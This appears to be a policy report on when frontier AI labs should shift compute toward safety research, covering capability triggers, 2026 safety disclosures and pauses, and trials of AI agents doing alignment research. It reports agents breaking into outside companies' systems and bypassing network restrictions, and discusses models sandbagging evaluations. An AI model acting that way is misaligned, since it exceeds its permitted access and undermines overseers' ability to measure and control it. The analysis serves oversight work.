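The ratings came from Anthropic's models. That creates a conflict of interest for the lab and possibly for the model, since a misaligned AI would have reason to understate how much it was doing. Outside researchers could instead rate a random sample of projects. If they rated 400 and found that Claude led 26 percent of them, their margin of error would be about 4 points, which is precise enough for a trigger. It would be harder to agree on what counts as leading a project and to stop the lab from changing the definition later.

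The labs' safety frameworks describe similar levels in words. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement when a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical" requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The speed test is a lagging indicator, as OpenAI says. After three months at that pace, a lab would already have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 rate.

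### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't rely on tasks at all. Labs begin building a language model by pretraining it, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

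−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* scores models on how well they predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, where lower is better. The scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and the newest model gave it 47 percent.

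Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until researchers reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

A lab could reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's log-perplexity as falling about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then. A lab would take nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the slower rate, but under five months at the faster one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A perplexity trigger would fire whatever the cause, so it would avoid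 the attribution question that complicates Anthropic's test.

The main weakness of perplexity as a trigger is that it misses progress after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 45-fold, while OpenAI's trend line for log-perplexity fell by only about 0.05. Much of the gain came from teaching models to reason at length, which OpenAI acknowledges doesn't lower perplexity. A lab facing a perplexity limit could keep advancing by putting more effort into that later training.

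Comparisons between labs are also difficult. Suppose one lab's model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token, while another's splits it into 300 and has a loss of 0.65. The second model has the lower loss per token but the higher total loss, 195 against 190, so it predicted the passage slightly worse. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on a text of their own. They would find it harder to correct for a lab whose training data happened to contain more text of that kind, or one that deliberately left such text out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other lab's figures are available for comparison.

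Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than counting compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | How a lab could avoid the trigger | Who can check |
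|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours (5 to 66); GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Underperform on the tasks | METR, if it can test the model |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | Underperform, or keep the model internal | Anyone, for public models |
| Research speed-up | Anthropic: 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Dispute the baseline or the cause | Evaluators with inside access |
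| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic: 26% in August | Redefine "leads" | Anthropic |
| Log-perplexity | OpenAI: about 0.76 | Improve models after pretraining | OpenAI |

### Starting early enough

The level that should start the shift is lower than the level at which it must be finished. If measuring, deciding and moving labor take d months in all and horizons double every D months, a lab that wants to finish at a horizon of T hours has to start at

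T × 2^(−d/D).

If the delay is six months and the horizon doubles every four months, a shift meant to be complete at a 40-hour horizon must start at about 14 hours. METR's January 2026 analysis found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would lower the starting point to about 10 hours. The Institute for Progress uses an older estimate of roughly seven months. The table shows the starting horizon, in hours, for each doubling time.

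| Total delay | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 6 months | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 12 months | 2 | 5 | 12 |

The delay in shifting labor matters as much as the growth rate. If doublings take 89 days, cutting the delay from six months to three raises the starting threshold at least as much as assuming seven-month doubling instead of four-month does. A company can give its AI agents new instructions overnight, but most of the six months goes to finding out what its models can do. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, when Anthropic had already finished training at least two more. If that is typical, a six-month allowance leaves ten weeks to decide what to do, plan projects and move the labor.

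By these figures, a shift aimed at 40 hours should already have begun. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 10-hour line in February 2026 on METR's central estimate, and that spring METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above the 14-hour line. Using the 10-hour line would also have settled the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, since all three of its readings are above 10 hours.

Underestimating the growth rate does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a lab starts the shift at 14 hours, expecting four-month doublings. If doublings actually take seven months, it finishes the shift at about 26 hours, four or five months sooner than it needed to. If AI speeds up its own development and doublings take two months, the lab finishes at about 113 hours, nearly three times the intended level. A schedule meant to work during an acceleration shouldn't use the growth rate from before it.

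Perplexity falls by 0.156 a year, or about 0.08 in six months, so a lab that wanted to finish a six-month shift by the time perplexity reached 0.70 should have started at about 0.78. OpenAI has already trained a model with perplexity below that level.

### Labs and models that underperform

AI companies have competed for high scores on METR's chart, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, because investors and customers watch it. If a high score also took away a fifth of a lab's compute, the lab would have some reason to score lower. It could do so without training its model to fail, by submitting an earlier version, giving the model a small budget for each task, or leaving out the tools its own researchers use.

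The AI Futures Project would give models extra training before the test and have AI auditors search a lab's research records for signs that someone trained the model to underperform. A schedule could use the higher of the scores from before and after the extra training. If a model's horizon was 12 hours as submitted and 30 hours after a week of training on similar tasks, the schedule would use 30 hours.

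Spending is another check on a lab's claims about its models. METR saw how much Anthropic spent over time on running AI agents. A lab that calls its models mediocre researchers while devoting a rapidly growing part of its compute to running them as researchers should explain why. It could hide the spending under another heading, but it would also have to hide it from the auditors who measure its safety share.

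A model might also underperform without the lab wanting it to. OpenAI expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested, and expects today's main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. The lab and its auditors would then both want to find the model's true capability level, so the lab would be more likely to cooperate. But tests that rely on the model's effort would be less trustworthy when a schedule most depended on them. This is a reason to include measures like perplexity that don't require the model to complete a task.

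### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm is a shift that turns out to be unnecessary or far too early. Suppose a lab raises safety from 5 to 25 percent of all compute by cutting capability research from 50 to 30 percent, then reverses the change after three months. By Gan's square-root rule, it loses roughly three weeks of capability progress. If it takes the compute from customers instead, their share falls from 45 to 25 percent, a cut of about 44 percent for those three months. In both cases the lab gets three months of additional safety research, some of which will be useful later.

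Missing the real moment could be far worse. Suppose M is the harm of a missed alarm, F the harm of a false one, and p the chance that a model has reached the trigger level. Starting the shift does less expected harm than waiting if

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, the lab should start the shift when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, treated loosely as a probability range, gives about an 8 percent chance that its true time horizon was above 40 hours and about a 43 percent chance that it was above 14. With a 14-hour threshold, a rule based on the central estimate of 12 hours would have waited, while a rule based on the probability would have started the shift.

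Noisy measurements are thus a reason to act earlier, though labs will tend to cite them as a reason to wait. But after two or three false alarms, executives and officials may stop taking the trigger seriously, and a lab that can't get its compute back will fight hard against the first shift. A shift would be easier to accept if it expired after six months unless a second measurement confirmed the first.

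### Thresholds and sliding scales

With a single threshold, a small difference in the reading has a large effect. A model at 39 hours leaves the safety share at 5 percent and a model at 41 raises it to 25, so a lab near the line has every reason to argue about two hours. The alternative is a formula. For example, the safety share could start at 5 percent and rise by 10 points each time the horizon doubled beyond 10 hours, up to a maximum of 25:

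safety share = 5% + 10% × log₂(horizon ÷ 10 hours).

Under the formula, the safety share would still reach 25 percent at 40 hours, but it would differ by less than one point between 39 and 41 hours. If the number of hours doubled every four months, the share would rise by 2.5 points a month for eight months, which a large company could probably manage. The lab would have a small reason to underperform at every level instead of a large one near the threshold. It would also get some practice at moving labor before the stakes are highest.

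A formula doesn't solve the problem of measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest reading would put the safety share at about 7 percent, while its other two readings would put it at 25 percent. A formula also suits gradual change better than sudden change. If researchers suddenly found that a model could fully automate their work, eight months would be too long to wait for the share to climb, so a sensible schedule would have a formula for ordinary progress and a threshold for emergencies.

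### Incidents and combinations

Incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, can also serve as triggers, and they provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a test is scored. But incidents come after at least some harm, and outsiders get most of their information about them from the labs. Counting incidents also penalizes labs that monitor well, because they find more. A schedule could reduce that problem by raising the safety share much more for an incident that outsiders discover than for one the lab reports itself.

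Incident counts need careful interpretation when incidents are rare. If serious incidents happen once a year on average, the chance of three or more in a given six months is about 1 percent. If the rate rises to eight a year, the chance is about 76 percent. Three in six months is therefore a reasonably clear sign that the rate has risen, though part of the rise might come from labs running many more agents.

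The decision to shift can depend on several signals instead of one. Suppose three independent signals each have an 80 percent chance of firing in time when the danger is real and a 10 percent chance of firing when it isn't.

| Rule | Fires when the danger is real | Fires when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three signals to trigger the shift limits both false alarms and missed triggers, but only if the signals fail for different reasons. The time horizon and Epoch's index both rely on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so a model that deliberately underperforms on tests would lower both, and both miss messier work. A better set might include one test of ability, one measure of the lab's pace and one count of what its AI agents are doing, each checked by different people.

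Whether the 2026 readings would trigger the shift depends on the rule. Anthropic has acknowledged crossing its own speed-up line, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40 hours on two of three readings, but Epoch's public index showed no acceleration as of August. A rule that required only one signal would already have triggered the shift, while a rule that required all of them would not have, partly because the index doesn't include the models that Anthropic's researchers were using.

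## How much labs gave to safety in 2026, and what moved them

No frontier lab had published a schedule for its safety share by the end of November 2026, so no lab was obliged to move compute in response to those readings. OpenAI and Anthropic still moved some resources toward safety, OpenAI mainly after incidents and Anthropic mainly on its leaders' judgment. Both also disclosed figures that give a rough idea of how much went to safety.

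### The disclosed figures

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic posted on 17 September, gives the most carefully defined figure. It estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research in a sample week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates that week to 13–20 July. When work served safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and it therefore called the estimate conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If such mixed work used 4 percent of research compute, for example, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 8 percent.

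Five days before the post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That may be true of its staff or its policy work, but few people would take the phrase to mean 6 percent of research compute.

News reports disagree about what a second Anthropic figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out itself. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, agrees that safety got between 6 and 12 percent, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes instead says that 12 percent of all research compute goes to AI-driven research.

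If Reuters and Bloomberg are right, Anthropic has disclosed that safety gets 12 percent of its AI research labor, the total that matters most for crunch time. That is 120 times the 0.1 percent that Cotra guessed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so 12 percent would be about 3,600 agents if each used the same amount of compute. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research gets 12 percent of research compute and safety gets 6 percent, so safety's share of AI research labor could be anything from zero to half, depending on how much of the safety research is AI-driven.

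Neither figure is a share of the company's total compute. Even if research took 73 percent of that total, about the share Anthropic used for everything other than serving paying customers, 6 percent of research compute would be only 4.4 percent of the total.

OpenAI's figures are less precise. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. We can't tell from the size of that shift how much compute safety had before or has now. In Gan's reference lab, where safety starts with 5 percent of all compute, moving 5 to 10 points would double or triple safety's share and slow capability research by about 5 to 11 percent. But if Chen meant 5 to 10 percent of training compute, the reference lab would move only 2.5 to 5 points.

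OpenAI has also estimated that its new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. Overhead is normally measured as a fraction of the work being monitored. If the reference lab monitored all its capability research at that rate without using more chips, about 42 of its 50 points would go to the research and 8 to the monitors. Capability research would slow by about 9 percent. A lab that counted monitoring as safety could then report that its safety share had risen from 5 to 13 percent without starting any new alignment projects.

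| Figure | What it measures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work in one July week | AI research compute |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work within AI-driven research (Reuters, Bloomberg), or all AI-driven research (EconoTimes) | Compute for AI-driven research, or all AI research compute |
| OpenAI, 5–10% | An increase in safety work | OpenAI's compute |
| OpenAI, about 20% | The added cost of monitoring | The work being monitored |

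Nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers, because one is a level, one a change and one an ongoing overhead, each measured against a different total. The labs may also define safety work differently. Anthropic also uses compute to screen every action its research agents take, and Soni doesn't say whether the 6 percent includes that compute.

If monitoring overhead stays at 20 percent, the compute for monitoring grows automatically with the labor it monitors, a feature that a schedule needs. Alignment research gets more compute only when somebody decides to give it more.

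### What the companies moved

Anthropic's July week came before every move in the table, so the 6 percent is a baseline for judging them. The table leaves out Chen's shift, the only move anyone has expressed as a share of compute.

| Date in 2026 | Move | What set it off | Did a published rule require it? | When it ends | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that falls short of stricter controls | Capability finding | Partly | When the work meets the controls | OpenAI |
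| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Incident | No | Largest run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Incident | No | When OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | OpenAI |
| By 30 November | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers and dozens of technical staff, with over 100 more to follow | Judgment | No | No date given | Anthropic |
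| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Judgment | No | January, if Anthropic is satisfied | Anthropic and evaluators it admits |
| 30 November | Anthropic starts a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | Judgment | No, but the wait is now a published rule | 14 days after each model finishes training | Anthropic and evaluators it admits |

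### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pause of 7 August came after the company found it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, which gave the company at least some reason to pause. But the framework doesn't say how much compute should go to developing those safeguards.

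OpenAI's pause, announced on 18 August, had a different cause. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

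No framework had required this. In mid-September Altman said that labs had written their safety frameworks mainly for releasing finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now also writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any reinforcement-learning run it expects to make a model much more capable.

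Six days later, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives that sequence. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The two accounts show how hard it can be to establish afterwards what prompted a discretionary decision, even a public one.

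OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but only OpenAI could decide when that condition was met. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say when it had ended or what evidence had led OpenAI to end it.

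These pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop valuable work without a rule requiring it, but not how much labor moved to safety. That matters because, in Gan's comparison, a pause does far more good if the freed compute goes to safety research than if it serves customers. Altman and Brockman say the September pause was for safety and security work, which could have included a lot of alignment research or been mostly repairs to the company's network.

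### Amodei's two essays

Amodei argued in a September 2026 essay that Anthropic needed both to invest in preventing harm and to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

His second essay, on 30 November, turned this into a few concrete steps, including the delay of at least six weeks to the company's next pretraining run. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, reports that he called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

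Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The company had been listed for only eleven days and the price may have risen for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that slowing down does a lab little financial harm. But it counts against the claim that shareholders will always force a lab to hurry.

Reports differ on the staff moves the essay described. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), says that dozens of employees from technical teams had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says that more than 100 people had already moved from the main capability teams. The difference matters because planned moves can still be cancelled. Anthropic's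 separate move of about 150 product engineers may include some of the same people, so adding the figures together could count them twice.

Even an exact headcount would not give the safety share of staff without the number of technical employees, and it would count different kinds of work together. La Nación reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those fixes make it harder for thieves or a misbehaving model to get at the company's systems, but they don't show how to align the next model. InfoCom and WPXI report people and dates but not how much compute the transferred staff will get. OpenAI's earlier superalignment team had people and a public promise of compute, but its work suffered because the chips didn't arrive.

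Amodei also proposed five rules for legislation: risk assessments that cover internal training, mandatory testing, evaluators with employee-like access, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps improve future ones, and a power to block training or deployment when capabilities pass a threshold without matching progress on safeguards. None sets a share of compute for safety.

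Altman and Brockman's statement of the same day takes a similar approach. They want labs to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and they think the first test should be whether people can monitor the models. Both companies now favor if-then commitments about safeguards. These would make safety research more valuable to a lab that wants to advance, but the lab would still decide how much to spend on it.

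### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period is the closest any lab has come to adopting a schedule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full. The rule exempts safety research and applies again to each new frontier model.

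The rule changes which model capability researchers can use but not how much labor they get. If Anthropic runs 30,000 agents and 3,600 work on safety, those 3,600 can switch to the new model during the wait while the other 26,400 continue with the old one. Safety's share of AI research labor stays at 12 percent, but for two weeks all of the newest model's research labor goes to safety. To use this head start well, the lab could also move some of the 26,400 agents to safety for the two weeks, which the rule permits but doesn't require.

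How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how often it trains new models. Anthropic finished training at least two in the sixteen weeks after mid-July, or perhaps one every eight weeks. If each one advanced the frontier, capability researchers would be without the newest model for two weeks out of eight. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants in law, would be longer than eight weeks, so researchers would get each model only after the next one had been trained.

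Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer absurdly small. He assumes for the sake of argument that it takes six more generations of Claude to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a dangerous level. Six two-week waits would add up to twelve weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because the older model keeps working during each wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. Even a short wait would let the company practice separating capability research from safety research inside its own systems, which any larger schedule would require.

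But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and what a piece of research is for. A project to make Claude more reliable during long tasks could be described as either alignment or capabilities. The rule wouldn't constrain Anthropic much unless the company had its evaluators review such cases.

### Who could check

Anthropic says outside evaluators from several organisations will monitor measures like its compute shares. If they do, 2027 could bring the first safety shares confirmed by someone other than the lab. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the plan to embed evaluators an excellent commitment but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. He reports that labs are letting evaluators in without full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property. Compute records are among a lab's more sensitive information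 because they show which research directions it thinks are promising.

Outsiders also depend on labs to learn about the incidents that set off many of these moves. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a security test in May, but Google disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A schedule triggered by public reports of such incidents would have raised the safety share four months late. OpenAI has since promised regular reports on unexpected behavior by its models, which would help if other labs did the same and someone could confirm that nothing was missing.

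A public log can make a company's changes of plan easier to follow. In May Anthropic logged that it had moved the target for the first phase of its "moonshot" safety projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted to put the resources into a broader safety goal first. The entry shows that safety projects were competing with one another for resources months before the company began moving people in from elsewhere. Neither company keeps a public log like this for compute.

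### Discretion against a schedule

Discretion has some advantages. A schedule tied to capability scores would not have been triggered by an agent slipping past network restrictions, because the agent may have been no more capable than the day before. OpenAI's managers could stop a training run as soon as they understood the problem. Someone writing a schedule in 2025 would have struggled to foresee most of the incidents of 2026, let alone choose the right response to each.

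It was worse at preparing for growth that people could foresee. At the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the sliding scale based on time horizons would have called for a safety share of at least

5% + 10% × log₂(16 ÷ 10) ≈ 12%.

Anthropic's share in July, converted to a share of all compute, was around 4 percent. The scale is invented, and 12 percent may be wrong. But any schedule that rose with capabilities would have begun shifting resources to safety before the summer's incidents, while both labs made their main changes afterward.

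When labs set their own safety shares, a lab that raises its share also bears the disadvantage alone. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, which suggests that its safety share partly reflects what it thinks its rivals will do. Both companies describe the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would rather slow down together but neither gains by slowing first.

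Another weakness is that Anthropic's criteria for stopping work or ending a delay are unclear. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. The January decision on pretraining has the same problem on a smaller scale, because "satisfied" could mean that a new monitoring method passed a test or that a rival had released a better model and the delay had become painful. Anthropic could settle this in advance by publicly listing two or three results it expects to have by January, then reporting which ones it got.

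The 2026 record probably makes leaving safety staffing to labs' discretion look better than it is. Labs announce when they move people to safety but have little reason to announce when those people go back. Any moves back will come in 2027, and a lab could make them without breaking any published rule.

Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, so its next compute figure will be a useful test, but easy to misread. If the compute freed by the pretraining delay goes to customers, safety's share of research compute will rise even if safety researchers get no more compute. Reporting the amount of safety compute alongside the share, averaged over a quarter, would show whether the people who moved in November got compute for their work.

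## Experiments with AI systems doing alignment research

Moving people and compute to safety helps only if AI agents can turn them into useful safety research. In several tests of this in 2026, agents did very well when a computer could score every attempt. On open-ended questions, they handled the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected.

### What 97 percent measures

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's $18,000 experiment with nine copies of Claude. The Institute for Progress summarizes it as a "97% performance improvement vs. 23%" for two human researchers with a similar time budget. This summary is misleading about both the percentages and the time.

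Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for AI that is smarter than they are. In the main test, the student had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score).

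The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible score is 80 percent. Recovering 23 percent of the 20-point gap would bring the student to about 65 percent, and recovering 97 percent would bring it to about 79 percent.

The agents worked a total of 800 hours over five days. The two researchers had seven days, which gave them 112 hours between them if they worked eight-hour days, about a seventh as much. The researchers also only tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers as they liked for scoring.

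The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems and 47 percent on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best recovered 75 percent on math but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap, so the 97 percent method may never have had a production test. They tried only one idea and suspect that they drew out the model's knowledge too crudely.

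### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a task closer to what labs do before releasing a model. They had to train ten bad behaviors out of small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

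For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's math, knowledge or instruction-following.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40, compared with an ordinary average of 57. This made it hard for the agents to score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

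The agents' best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, a tool that stages long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When the agents optimized against only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

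For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

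The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference between agents and people further. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average across six researchers' proposals. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best person closed roughly two thirds of the gap without any trial runs.

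Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. This fits the additive model of human and AI work, at least for problems with a score, but the agents were already relying on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent. The researcher's ideas may have added little because the agents already had so much guidance from earlier work.

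In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic says the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the agent optimized for the same ten failures that the test measured, while production training has to cover many others. Nobody checked whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

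### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished conference paper. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for chips. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

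The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours and argued in its paper that no such detector could exist.

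AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, but it used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample. Before the experiment, the median guess among a dozen of the study's co-authors was that an agent had a 30 percent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. If that was right, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The logs are stronger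 evidence than the grades because the same mistakes recurred across models and questions.

| Experiment | Task | AI agents | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model using a weak teacher | 9 agents, 800 hours in all, $18,000 | 2 researchers, 7 days | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% |
| Chen and colleagues, small models | Reduce ten alignment failures | 5 agents per failure, up to 48 hours, about $4 per agent-hour | 28 researchers, up to 8 hours each, $150 per hour | Agents' best method ahead on all seven failures compared |
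| Chen and colleagues, early Opus 4.8 | Reduce the same ten failures together | Claude Sonnet 5, about 60 hours | None; compared with the released model | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer two unpublished research questions | One main agent per question, 6 days, up to $3,000 of model usage | The original authors, who took months | Scores of 2/6 and 1/6 |

### Why extra labor favors work with a score

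When a computer can score the results, a lab can use more labor to get better results without more human judgment. If one attempt in a hundred works, a thousand attempts should yield about ten successes, and the computer can pick them out. Anthropic argues that volume might therefore make up for the agents' weaker sense of which ideas are promising. Without a score, somebody has to read all thousand reports, and the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could not reliably tell when their own work was good enough.

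In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy, and people may be systematically wrong about it. The researchers argue that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capability research. A capability team can train a model, test it and adjust, but an alignment team can't safely deploy a model to find out whether it would do something terrible.

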